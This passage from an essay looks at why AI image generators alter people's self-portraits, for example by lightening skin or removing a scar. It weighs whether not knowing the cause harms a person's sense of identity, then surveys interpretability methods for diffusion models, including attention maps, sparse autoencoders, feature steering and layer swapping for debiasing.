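| Chance | This seed happened to lead to a lighter face | Many more headshots from the same selfie |

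Her evidence consists of one selfie and one headshot. To see how little that settles, take any two of the explanations, A and B. By Bayes' rule, the headshot should change her view of them like this:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{headshot})}{P(B \mid \text{headshot})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{headshot} \mid A)}{P(\text{headshot} \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely this result was under each explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden instruction would produce a headshot like hers 60% of the time and skewed training data would do so 50% of the time. The fraction is then 1.2. If she first thought the two explanations equally likely, she should now favour the instruction by about 55 to 45, which is hardly enough to justify a complaint to the company.

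Generating more headshots would help her test only one of the four explanations, chance. If nine out of ten come out lighter, chance alone is an unlikely cause, but any of the other three would produce that result. She could also type "keep my skin tone exactly as it is". If that works, she will have a better headshot but still won't know why the others came out lighter, because a clear request might override either a learned tendency or a hidden instruction.

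Seo and colleagues had three editors with public weights, thousands of edited portraits and a remedy that seemed to work, but they still declined to attribute the lightening to the training data, the models' design or the generation process. They wrote that finding the cause would take further experiments that vary each of these, which the manager cannot do because she can change only her selfie and her prompt.

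## Why not knowing matters when the picture is of oneself

The clinic manager can't find out why her headshot shows lighter skin than her selfie, but she may not need to, since she can see that the picture is wrong and throw it away. If not knowing the cause harms her, that harm must be separate from the harm of the bad likeness. People who worry about this usually say that such pictures affect a person's identity, but "identity" can mean several things.

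### Likeness, self-understanding and classification

Identity can mean being recognizably the same person. In this sense, a headshot affects only how the manager looks in the picture, not who she is. If the likeness is poor, a patient who has seen the staff page may not recognize her in the corridor.

People also use the word to mean self-understanding, or what a person believes about who she is, how she looks and what she cares about. A headshot can change that understanding only indirectly, for example if she treats it as evidence of how she looks or as a standard she should meet.

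Finally, identity can mean how other people classify someone, such as by age, race, religion or apparent competence. A headshot affects this because most visitors to the clinic's website will see nothing else of her. When an app replaces a woman's hijab with hair, strangers classify her differently, even if her friends still recognize her and her faith has not changed.

Experiments confirm that altered portraits change how strangers judge people. The Star's *How using beauty filters can affect one's self-image and confidence* (2024) describes one in which each participant saw a face either with or without a beauty filter. The filtered faces seemed more attractive, and also more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 US adults rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people,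 but the ratings fell when the researchers disclosed the use of AI. The manager therefore has some reason to use her altered headshot and not disclose the alteration. If people then respond more warmly to the face on the website than to her own, their responses may affect how she sees herself.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a separate harm from opacity runs like this:

1. People understand themselves partly through pictures of themselves and through how others respond to them.
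2. Image generators now change those pictures, often in ways nobody requested.
3. A person who can't find out why a picture changed can't properly judge whether to accept the change, correct it or contest it.
4. Being unable to judge this about one's own image is a loss in itself.

If all four premises are true, opacity does harm beyond that of the inaccurate picture. The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the argument needs it. People use many devices they can't explain, such as printers, and nobody thinks this harms their sense of self. Not knowing might do special harm here only because the picture is part of what a person uses to understand herself.

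Judging a picture of oneself may require knowing its cause, even when the picture would look the same whatever the cause. Suppose the manager's kitchen light made her skin look darker than it is, and the app corrected for this. The headshot may then be closer to what her colleagues see, and she might reasonably accept it. Now suppose instead that the builder trained the model on the ratings of people who preferred lighter skin. The same headshot then reflects strangers' taste, and she may not want to use it. The cause also affects what she can do, since she can complain to somebody about a hidden instruction but not about an unlucky seed.

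The word "properly" makes the third premise easier to accept than "can't judge" would. The manager can always reject a headshot because she dislikes it. But she is worse at deciding what to do about it if she doesn't know why it came out that way, and that weaker claim is enough for the argument.

### The intercepted self

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, offer a philosophical basis for the first premise. They describe the self as relational, an ongoing process, and reject the idea of an enclosed "I" with fixed interests. In their view, people become who they are and form their preferences through dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools.

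Generative AI "intercepts" this process when it anticipates something a person would otherwise do or work out. Schiller and colleagues look for interception in three areas: the things people make, the everyday contexts in which they act, and their relation to their own desires. Their main examples are writing tools, AI assistants and companion chatbots. For example, an assistant that plans someone's evening from past behaviour may make it harder for that person to discover that they want something different.

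A headshot app can intercept self-presentation in a similar way. Before a photograph, the manager might consider whether to smile or cover her scar. The app returns a picture with both already decided. Schiller and colleagues also warn that AI output tends towards an average that rarely reflects the prompter's social position and history, and this fairly describes how the app changed her face.

Schiller and colleagues ask whether people can fully own a decision that an assistant planned for them. They use an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to explain what owning an action requires. A willing addict and an unwilling addict may act on the same craving, but only the willing addict endorses it. By analogy, the manager would own her altered portrait if she endorsed it.

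This is a problem for the argument about opacity, because she could endorse the portrait without knowing why the app changed it. A defender of the argument might answer that such an endorsement is fragile. If she approves of the lighter skin because she thinks the app corrected the lighting, she may change her mind when she hears about the raters.

Schiller and colleagues don't make this argument about opacity, and they mention DALL-E and Midjourney only in a list of AI tools. They come closest when they cite Sherry Turkle, who observed that early users tried to understand how a computer's parts worked together, but Apple's icons led people to experience it as a sealed object with set functions. Schiller and colleagues suspect that AI assistants will further reduce people's practical involvement in what their devices do. Their concern is about tasks such as keeping a calendar, so applying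 it to pictures of people's faces is an inference.

### An artist and her twin

The artist Jane Prophet's case is much closer to the manager's. *My more-than-human digital twin* (Prophet, 2025) describes three weeks in August and September 2024 when Prophet, then 60, tried to make a realistic video self-portrait with RunwayML, a commercial generator. She trained a custom character, also called Jane, on photographs of her own head and shoulders.

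Jane often had blue or green eyes, although Prophet's are brown and her prompt specified brown. When Prophet asked for "short bare dirty fingernails", she got long, bright red ones. Prompting for an unmarried woman produced more rings. Jane also kept smiling even when the prompt included "serious" or "frowning".

Prophet spent hours comparing life-sized versions of Jane on a large monitor. When she got up for tea and saw herself in a mirror, she would, for a moment, not recognize herself. She also began to notice things about her real face, including that she doesn't smile when she concentrates. This is direct testimony that generated portraits can affect self-understanding, though it comes from one person who studied them far more intensively than most users do.

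Unlike Schiller and colleagues, Prophet discusses opacity explicitly, describing her project as engaging with the "black box" of AI and calling for more transparency about training data. Her own explanations of the pictures are mostly guesses. She suspects that the manicures came from images on sites such as Pinterest and Instagram, that the smile came from selfies, and that the name "Jane" may have added its own associations. Because she couldn't check any of this, she had to correct the pictures by trial and error. For example, "androgynous" had little effect on Jane's figure, but "androgenic", a word normally used for male hormones, brought it closer to Prophet's own. Her experience is good support for the claim that opacity makes a portrait harder to correct.

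Prophet's account is weaker support for the claim that opacity disturbed her sense of self. She doesn't attribute the episode at the mirror to not knowing why Jane looked as she did, and hours of staring at near-likenesses could explain it just as well. She later felt closer to some of the unfamiliar Janes after giving them a clone of her own voice, even though this didn't help her understand why their faces looked as they did.

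### What the studies measured

*Children Reflect on their AI-Generated Portraits* (Zanardi, Dedò and Landoni, 2025), the largest study of AI self-portraits closely relevant to this argument, involved 26 ten-year-olds. Each child chose a plant, an animal and a job, gave each an adjective, and put the three adjectives into a prompt that began "a person from elementary school who is". Bing Image Creator made four pictures per prompt. The children picked one, noted what they would change and later wrote about the experience.

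The researchers classified 87% of the 101 pictures as showing light skin and 56% as showing boys. The share of boys was close to that in the class, where 15 of the 26 children (58%) were boys. But one girl who had chosen "adventurous" could not get a portrait of herself as a girl, however she changed the prompt.

Most children asked for changes, usually to small details. One asked about a chicken that had appeared in the foreground for no apparent reason. A good number also wanted skin or facial features closer to their own. Still, many settled for a picture that was good enough, and the researchers warn that this early satisfaction can stop children from thinking further about whom the system represents badly.

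Some of the children blamed the mistakes on the data that computer scientists had chosen, while others blamed their own vague prompts, but they had no way to check. A child who blames her wording for a mistake the model tends to make anyway may keep rewording the prompt and never complain, roughly as the argument about opacity predicts. But the researchers didn't tell any of the children the true reason for a mistake, so they couldn't measure whether knowing it would have helped. The pictures were also made from the children's descriptions of themselves rather than from photographs.

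Experiments on beauty filters offer better evidence that altered pictures affect people. In one described by PsyPost, a team including Makenzie Schroeder of the University of Missouri randomly assigned 187 people to use a slimming filter on their own image, watch someone else use it, or use a filter that only added a blue tint. According to The Psychologist, people who had slimmed their own image compared their real appearance with the filtered version more often and felt significantly worse about themselves. This supports the first premise, at least in the short term. It also shows that harm doesn't require much opacity, because a slimming filter's purpose is obvious.

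The systematic review *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* includes two 2026 surveys with 780 users of AI beauty filters in total. People used the filters more if the filtered face matched their ideal self. But each survey questioned people only once, so the surveys can't show whether filters make people unhappy with their faces or whether people who are already unhappy with their faces use filters more.

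None of these studies isolates the effect of opacity. To do that, researchers would have to give all participants similarly altered portraits and vary only what each person was told about the change. They could lighten the portraits with an open-weight editor, using a method they controlled so that they knew the true cause. They could then tell everyone what had changed but only some people why, and compare what the two groups did with their portraits and how they saw themselves some months later. Without such an experiment, the claim that opacity adds a harm of its own rests on reasoning and a few suggestive cases.

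### Painters and cameras distort too

People have never had a neutral picture of themselves. Court painters flattered their patrons, and most sitters for early photographs knew nothing about the chemistry. *The Unpredictable Self* (Shang, 2025) traces this history from mirrors to digital images. One example, from the film scholar Richard Dyer, is the school photograph in which either the Black pupils' faces look like blobs or the white pupils' faces look bleached. Phone cameras distort in other ways. Shang cites the artist Hito Steyerl's account of software that cleans up noisy pictures partly by consulting the owner's earlier photographs.

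This history is a good reason not to treat AI portraits as wholly new. But the argument about opacity applies to the school photograph as well. A Black pupil who didn't know about the limits of film might have thought she simply photographed badly.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because the way it changes a face can vary from one picture to the next. An image generator may keep a person's scar in one headshot and remove it in another. A lens is more predictable, and a photographer who tests it once will know roughly what it does to the next sitter. A portrait painter can be inconsistent too, but the sitter can at least ask him why he narrowed her nose.

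### Rejecting the picture and trying again

The manager can also make another headshot, or go to a photographer. For many users this is probably enough. If the first headshot was a fluke, a second one will fix it without anyone having to explain what went wrong.

Trying again works less well when the model tends to produce the same feature each time. Prophet tried again many times and kept getting painted nails, and the "adventurous" girl kept getting pictures of boys. If an app lightened the manager's skin in nine headshots out of ten, she would need ten attempts on average to get one with the right skin tone, and that one might have the wrong nose.

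She also has to notice the change before she can reject it. Mischa Anouk Smith, who was given a new smile and cheekbones she hadn't asked for, wrote in Marie Claire that the edits were "subtle enough to feel plausible". Riccio (2025), in *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, compares beauty filters to eyeglasses, using the philosopher Don Ihde's idea that some tools work by dropping out of the user's awareness. The filtered face is idealized but still recognizable, so a good likeness can make the alteration harder to spot.

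An app could remedy that problem fairly simply by showing the original and the new portrait side by side, with the changed areas marked. The manager could then see that her face had changed without anyone having to work out why. Some of what people call the black box problem in portraits is a failure to show them this comparison.

### Whether the model only mirrors society

Companies sometimes explain their generators' pictures with a metaphor. After the complaints about Lensa's avatars, a spokesperson for the app's owner, Prisma Labs, told The New York Times that "A.I. is holding a mirror to our society". *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024) analysed 135 English-language press articles about the app and found that journalists often criticized its harms but treated them as unavoidable. Miltner calls this a "discourse of inevitability" and argues that it helps the companies,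 because blaming society draws attention away from their own policies and design choices.

The mirror metaphor is partly right. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training data included many sexist or racist pictures and captions from the internet. But unlike a mirror, these systems often don't show what is in front of them. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan evaluators classified 60% of the generated pictures of their country as demeaning, probably in part because the pictures showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

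Some of the Lensa articles Miltner collected also point to choices made by Prisma, the app's maker. Nicole Clark, a Polygon writer who is Taiwanese and white, looked more East Asian in the app's "Kawaii" theme and white in "Light" and "Fantasy". Prisma chose to sell the "Kawaii" theme, even if society may well associate the word with East Asia. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who has Asian heritage, received 100 avatars. She was topless in 14 of them and wore skimpy clothes in a sexualized pose in another 16. Prisma had decided to build a portrait app on a model trained with this data, even if the data was to blame for the images.

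Miltner studied what journalists wrote, so her results don't show how customers understood their own avatars. But even if the mirror claim were entirely true, it would still give the customer a reason to want an explanation. She uploaded her photographs to get a picture of herself, and if the result mainly reflects other people's prejudices, she needs to know that so she doesn't take it as information about her own face.

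### Whether an explanation would undo the harm

People can know how a picture misleads and still feel worse after seeing it. In another experiment, reported by PsyPost, participants saw either conventionally beautiful models or a matched set that included fuller bodies, older faces and visible skin conditions. Seeing the conventional models generally lowered self-esteem. According to the article, feminist ideals help women criticize such images but may not improve how they feel about their own bodies.

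Some evidence suggests that showing people what changed in a picture can help. In *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026), an experiment with 265 women, posts that paired idealized content with its unedited counterpart raised body appreciation. But the experiment used social media posts, not the women's own AI portraits, and comparing two versions of a picture doesn't explain why they differ.

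An explanation could even make the manager feel worse. She might dismiss a lighter face as a glitch, then be upset to learn that people had rated faces like hers as less attractive. So the objection is probably right about feelings, or at least nobody has shown it to be wrong.

The argument is stronger when it concerns what she can do. Knowing the cause would help her choose between taking a new selfie, changing her prompt and complaining to the company, whether or not it made her feel better. A later section considers when the law entitles her to an explanation.

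### When an unexpected portrait is welcome

Opacity can also help make a self-portrait useful. Tóth, Kellerwessel and Ujhelyi (2025), in *Exploring the potential of AI-assisted self-representations in identity-focused art therapy*, asked five women aged 18 to 58 to represent themselves with Midjourney for up to 45 minutes. The women produced about 500 pictures, then discussed them in long interviews. One woman, given the pseudonym Zebra, asked for a picture of herself and her partner in old age, sitting in a garden. She didn't mention a background, and Midjourney added hills. Zebra took them as a symbol of the future, because she hopes to live in a hilly part of Hungary. Another participant, Little Mole, found angry goblins around a girl who was reading, and decided they were her own brain, holding her back from studying.

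Neither woman needed to know where the hills or the goblins came from. A true explanation, perhaps that many garden pictures have hills in them, might have made it harder to find a personal meaning. The women's experience is a counterexample to any general claim that opacity in a self-portrait is harmful. But Tóth and colleagues call their study exploratory and don't generalize from it. An interviewer was also there to help the women reflect, and one participant, Berry, said that talking about the pictures was essential.

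Some people have also welcomed unexpected portraits outside research interviews. Miltner found press reports of transgender and non-binary people who experienced "gender euphoria" when their Lensa avatars matched their gender identity, though not all trans users had such a good experience.

Shang argues that unpredictability gives artists new ways to explore how a person relates to an image, but warns that a growing distance between the two may lead to an identity crisis. The evidence for both claims is mostly artworks by Shang and other artists. For the video *Beats*, Shang turned on a face-slimming filter in a video-conferencing program. At a certain angle, the program kept detecting and losing the face, so the filter switched on and off and the face seemed to beat like a heart.

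Shang discovered the effect by accident and was happy to keep it. Shang and the women in the therapy study were exploring, but the clinic manager wanted a likeness for the staff page. Shang could also see what caused the beating, because the filter responded on screen as the face moved. The manager's app gives her only a finished headshot, so she can't see her scar disappear or see why it did.

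## Tools that look inside the model

A researcher with the model's weights could search its activations for the point where the clinic manager's scar went missing. Activations are long lists of numbers, so the researcher would need tools that turn them into something a person can read. The simplest is the attention map, which shows which parts of the picture each word of the prompt affected.

### Where each word acts

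In Stable Diffusion and similar models, the map comes from the proportions that cross-attention uses to blend the prompt into the picture. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) writes the calculation at step $t$ as

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

- $Q$ has a row of numbers for each region, computed from the activations there.
- $K$ has a row for each word, computed from the encoded prompt. Multiplying a region's row by a word's row, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how well the two match.
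- $d$ is the length of the rows. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length.
- Softmax turns each region's scores into proportions that add up to 1.

If a region scores 2 for "doctor" and 0 for "corridor", and the prompt has no other words, the proportions are about 0.88 and 0.12. The proportions for "doctor" across all regions form a map of that word.

A single run produces many maps because the model repeats the calculation at every step, in several layers, and in several parallel copies (called heads) within each layer. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged the maps to the size of the picture and combined them into one heat map per word. They tested the maps for nouns by checking whether they covered the right objects, and had people rate the maps for other words. They found that adjectives affect too much of the picture, so the "elderly"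 in "an elderly doctor in a corridor" might age the corridor as well.

Combining attention maps from all heads and steps hides the differences between them. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) therefore uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a given concept. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool for following words from step to step and seeing where two of them compete for the same area of the image.

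These maps cover only words in the prompt, which seriously limits their use for details the prompt leaves open. If the prompt is "a doctor", there is no map for "man". In newer models such as FLUX.1, researchers can't just add the word, because text and image tokens update each other in the same layers, so adding it would change the picture.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by sending extra words through the model's layers. These words take in information from the picture but pass none back, so the picture stays the same. At each layer, the method compares the attention output for every region with the output for every extra word, then averages the results over the last 10 of 18 layers.

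They tested the maps on real photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The scores below use the same overlap measure applied to Tinaz and colleagues' object predictions, but as a percentage, so a perfect match scores 100.

| Method | Image generator | Photos with one main object | Photos with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary attention maps | FLUX.1 Schnell | 59.9 | 27.0 |
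| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 Schnell | 71.0 | 51.4 |

The generator may explain part of DAAM's lower score. DAAM scored only 47.6 on photos with one main object when used with the older Stable Diffusion 2.

A good score means that a map matches an outline someone drew on a photograph. It doesn't show that the map can explain a model's choices, because the model didn't generate the photographs. For the corridor picture, ConceptAttention would presumably show that "man" covers the figure in the white coat, which is already clear from the picture. The map would look the same whether the word "doctor" or the starting noise had pushed the model towards drawing a man. Attention maps are more useful for finding a word that affected the wrong part of a picture, as when "elderly" makes the corridor look old.

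### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. People can then try to name these features. The method is meant to solve the problem of single units responding to several unrelated things. Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out when an image's layout and style settle during generation.

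In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes a picture in one to four steps. They generated pictures from 1.5 million captions and saved what each of four blocks of layers contributed at 256 positions in the picture, which gave them 384 million lists of 1,280 numbers per block.

An encoder turns each list, $h$, into a longer list, $s$, with an entry for each of 5,120 features. A decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from $s$. For every feature, it has learned a direction, which is a fixed list of 1,280 numbers. It multiplies each direction by that feature's entry in $s$, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this total as small as possible:

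$$\sum_i \left( \lVert h'_i - h_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert s_i \rVert_0 \right)$$

- $h_i$ is one saved list of activations and $h'_i$ is the rebuilt version. The first term adds up the squared differences between them, so it penalises poor reconstruction.
- $\lVert s_i \rVert_0$ is the number of features with a value other than zero. This term penalises long explanations.
- $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active feature.

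The number of nonzero entries can only change by whole numbers, so training can't reduce it gradually. Surkov and colleagues instead held it at $k$ by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero. They tried values of $k$ from 5 to 160.

The second term assumes that the explanation with the fewest features is the right one, which can be wrong. In the earlier toy model, a man adds 3 to unit A and 1 to unit B, grey hair adds 1 and 3, and a corridor adds 2 to each. If both units read 4, a sparse autoencoder can rebuild the readings exactly from "man" plus "grey hair" or from "corridor" at double strength. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first explanation and $\lambda$ for the second, so the autoencoder will return "corridor" even if the picture shows a grey-haired man. Ties like this should be much rarer with 1,280 numbers than with two, but the model may still use more features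 in its own computation than the shortest explanation contains.

### Naming a feature

The features come out of training without names. To name one, researchers look at the pictures in which it is most active. Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o for this. They gave it five pictures in which the feature was inactive, nine in which it was increasingly active and five in which it was most active, along with copies of the last two groups with the inactive areas masked. GPT-4o's labels included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Groups of people in collective settings".

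A label can be wrong even when it fits every example. If most of the white coats in the example pictures are on doctors, a feature that responds to white coats may get the label "doctors". To check the labels, the researchers took the 100 captions closest in meaning to each label and generated pictures from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of those pictures, compared with 6% of pictures generated from random captions. The labels are informative, but features were often inactive where their labels suggested they should be active. In some cases the label was probably wrong, and in others SDXL Turbo may not have drawn what the caption described. Automatic naming also worked for only one of the four blocks, as the researchers found GPT-4o's descriptions unsatisfactory for the other three.

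In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) automated the naming of features in FLUX.1 Schnell, a model with 12 billion weights. Their features scored better than single units, but they warn that the procedure may pick up simple properties such as colour. The same Gemini model also wrote and judged the descriptions, so it could have repeated its mistakes when judging.

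A newer approach is to draw what a feature responds to. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) does this for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on artistic styles. The method starts from an image, measures how strongly one feature activates, and adjusts the image's compressed form to increase that activation. After 100 adjustments, the decoder turns the result into a picture.

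This helped with one feature whose example pictures had no object or texture in common, so a person or a chatbot would have struggled to name it. The drawings consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the example pictures turned out to share that diagonal composition. Another feature produced human figures, but only at two of the three denoising steps the researchers tried.

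The drawings call for some caution. In normal use, the diagonal feature's activation reached only 3 to 4, but its drawings raised it to between 7 and 10.6, an extreme the model doesn't encounter when it makes a picture. The drawings also depend heavily on the settings. Another feature looked like a muddy crowd until the researchers strengthened one setting, and then it looked like cables. They tuned the settings by eye because the field has no accepted measure of how understandable such a drawing is, so they could have favored drawings that looked like something recognizable.

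### What a list of features leaves out

No sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations perfectly. When Surkov and colleagues allowed 10 active features per position, the rebuilt activations accounted for 73.7% of the variation in one block and 58.8% in another. Allowing 20 raised these figures to 78.8% and 66.5% but made the explanation longer. The missing part could easily include a small detail, such as a scar through one eyebrow.

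When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the pictures changed slightly, so in later tests they kept the original activations and added or subtracted single features. This avoids damaging the picture, but the part of the activations that no listed feature explains still affects it.

A sparse autoencoder can also score highly on reconstruction while giving researchers too little evidence to interpret most of its features. For *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators. One autoencoder accounted for 99.97% of the variation while using only 1.5% of its features. But only 0.5% of the features sampled from it had been active in 64 different pictures, the number the researchers required as evidence of a feature's meaning.

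Shabalin and colleagues found that most of the variation in FLUX.1 Schnell's activations lay in a few dozen directions. A sparse autoencoder trained in the ordinary way could score well by reconstructing those directions, and more than 99% of its features were dead, meaning that they were hardly ever active. The researchers suspect that the dominant directions may record things such as noise or image position, which would be of little help to someone asking about a doctor in the picture. Rescaling the activations before training reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

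The list of features also depends on how researchers make it. Shabalin and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with ITDA, a method that builds its list from saved activations. The two scored similarly for interpretability, but ITDA's features mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the sparse autoencoders' features captured more concrete things such as hats and faces. Xu and colleagues trained three types of sparse autoencoder and found that subtracting the average activation before training gave two of them 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features with enough example pictures.

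So two competent teams could examine the same layer and disagree about whether it has a feature for doctors. These comparisons varied the method or the settings. Repeating the training with only a different random start might change the features less. Surkov and colleagues cite preliminary results, mostly from language models, in which separate runs on similar data produced largely the same features.

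### Switching a feature on or off

A feature may be active whenever a picture contains glasses without affecting whether the model draws them. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature while the model is generating a picture, then compare the result with the picture generated from the same seed without the change.

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark of 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" instead of "pig". They ran both prompts from the same noise, then transferred the features that most distinguished the pig into the bunny's run. For most kinds of edit, they also subtracted the features that most distinguished the bunny. They measured how closely the resulting picture matched the pig prompt and how much it had changed overall.

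For eight of the nine kinds of edit, changing features matched the new prompt more closely than changing single units or whole activations, for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object. When the researchers tried to remove the laptop from a picture of a lion in a suit, the laptop reappeared elsewhere. Transferring whole activations also worked very well, so the main advantage of features is that a person can see what is being moved.

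The team also looked at what the four blocks do:

| Block | Apparent role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition | Removing it changed the framing and the size of objects, but the benchmark seldom picked its features |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | Changes had subtle effects |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | The benchmark picked its features most for adding, deleting or changing objects |
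| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | The benchmark picked its features most for colour, material, background and style |

The researchers call this division of labour a preliminary hypothesis. The benchmark may have underrepresented the composition block because the two pictures in each pair probably had similar compositions already, having started from the same noise and nearly the same words.

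In one example, the prompt was "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party". It didn't mention lights or tents, but the picture had strings of lights and what looked like tents or umbrellas in the background. Suppressing one feature removed lights, and suppressing another removed the tents. Both features had become active without anyone adding them, so this is better evidence about how the model made the picture than a test in which researchers insert a feature. But the researchers subtracted six times each feature's own activation, which goes well beyond switching it off. And even if the lights were there because a "lights" feature was active, the experiment doesn't show why it was active. The word "party" is a likely reason.

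Steering usually adds a feature to the model's internal activity. This shows that the feature can affect the picture, but not that the model uses it when left alone. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In FLUX.1 Schnell, Shabalin and colleagues found that a feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person".

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these steering tests, with 1,000 cases such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. For each case, they chose one feature by comparing the words of the request with the picture patches where each feature was most active. At best, steering with that single feature produced 86% of the improvement from using the full difference in activations between the original picture and one made with the desired prompt.

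That figure is probably a little generous, because the researchers picked the best strength for each case after seeing the scores and used the same network, SigLIP 2, to choose the features and to score the results. A stronger effect on the dress also didn't reliably leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The researchers suggest that what activates a feature is separate from what the feature changes. If so, a name based on example pictures describes only what activates it.

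### Swapping parts between two runs

Researchers can also study whole components instead of features. They make two pictures from the same seed with slightly different prompts, copy the output of one layer from the second run into the first, and check whether the first picture now looks more like the second. If it does, that layer carries information about the difference.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, used this test to look for stereotypes in two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Their paired prompts named the same occupation but a different gender or race. They swapped one layer at a time, only in the part of the model that handles the picture and only during the first 30% of the run. Each layer $l$ received a score:

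$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(x_l, x_{\text{target}})$$

Here $x_l$ is the picture after the swap, $x_{\text{target}}$ is the picture from the second prompt, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the researchers selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. Attention patterns suggested that the early layers set the rough structure, the middle ones bring in the word for the person's gender or race, and the late ones spread the result across the picture. Layer 26 showed little attention activity, so its role is mostly a guess.

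To reduce the stereotypes, the researchers trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, for each selected layer. The program adds these vectors to the activations early in the run and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 3, this method, called FairFlow, adds only 0.056 seconds. The researchers tested it on portraits of people in 100 occupations, with six seeds for each prompt.

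Their fairness score runs from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For two genders, it equals twice the share of pictures showing the less common one.

| Attribute | FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | FLUX.1-dev, FairFlow | Stable Diffusion 3, unchanged | Stable Diffusion 3, random layers | Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.600 | 0.113 | 0.430 | 0.597 |
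| Race | 0.164 | 0.489 | 0.176 | 0.506 | 0.656 |
| Gender and race together | 0.135 | 0.556 | 0.156 | 0.398 | 0.494 |

On FLUX.1-dev, the share of the rarer gender rose from about 4% to 30%. The pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, and their quality barely fell. Quality fell more, from 0.749 to 0.670 on an automated scale, when the researchers adjusted gender and race together on Stable Diffusion 3. A program classified the gender and race of each face, so its errors affect all the fairness scores.

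This is an impressive practical remedy but a weaker explanation of the stereotype. Using random layers achieved between 65% and 72% of FairFlow's improvement, so the selected layers matter more than others, but other layers can also change the outcome. Zaleska and colleagues found similar results when they steered random layers in Stable Diffusion XL.

The steering vectors are also a product of training. When the researchers instead used the difference in activations between the two runs, the gender score on Stable Diffusion 3 was 0.090, slightly worse than with no intervention. Vectors trained to produce the desired change worked. This shows that intervening in those layers can push the picture towards a woman, but the model may have produced a man through a different process.

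The prompts used to find the layers raise a similar doubt, because they stated a gender or race. Zaleska and colleagues could partly distinguish women requested in the prompt from women who appeared by default, so the layers that carry out a request may not be exactly the ones that determine gender or race when the prompt doesn't specify it.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence about how Stable Diffusion 3 fills in a person's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it. In this model, text and image tokens influence each other, and the internal numbers for a neutral prompt soon became more similar to those for the stereotyped version than to those for the opposite one. The researchers think there is a loop: the emerging picture of a man, for example, changes how the model represents the text, which then reinforces the man. When they steered the picture, the text numbers shifted away from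 the stereotype, which supports the first half of the loop. To test the second half, they could block the path from picture to text and see whether fewer men appear.

In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) offer an open-source toolkit for experiments like these, including swapping, removing and steering components. In one demonstration, they used about 1,000 paired prompts to train an intervention that adds spectacles to people and characters drawn by SDXL Turbo. It worked for the cartoon lion Simba when applied early in the network, but for the pirate Jack Sparrow it worked best when applied late. Jack Sparrow's picture then matched its original prompt less well. Where a concept is located may therefore depend on the prompt, and average scores for each layer, like those used to build FairFlow, can hide such differences.

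### Who can use these tools

Every method above needs the activations from inside a run, and the causal tests also need a way to change them before the run finishes. Chen and colleagues therefore describe FairFlow's user as the provider or platform operator.

Hardware can be an obstacle for outside researchers who work with open-weight models. In work by Shabalin and colleagues, FLUX.1 Schnell and its main text encoder took up 48 gigabytes of memory. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed about 12 hours on eight data-centre processors for their study, even though they reused a sparse autoencoder that another team had trained.

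The clinic manager could try some of this in a web browser. Surkov and colleagues host demonstrations for SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX that let visitors paint a feature onto part of a picture. One of their examples gives a pirate's face the texture of a tiger. She would learn something about how features work in those models, but she couldn't load her headshot to find out why it has lighter skin.

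If the manager's app runs on a closed model, neither she nor the app's developer can use any of these tools on it, nor can they use activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations in words. An engineer at the provider could suppress a feature associated with pale skin and see whether her own skin tone came back, if the company had kept her selfie, the final prompt, the seed and the settings.

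## Asking the system in plain language why it drew something

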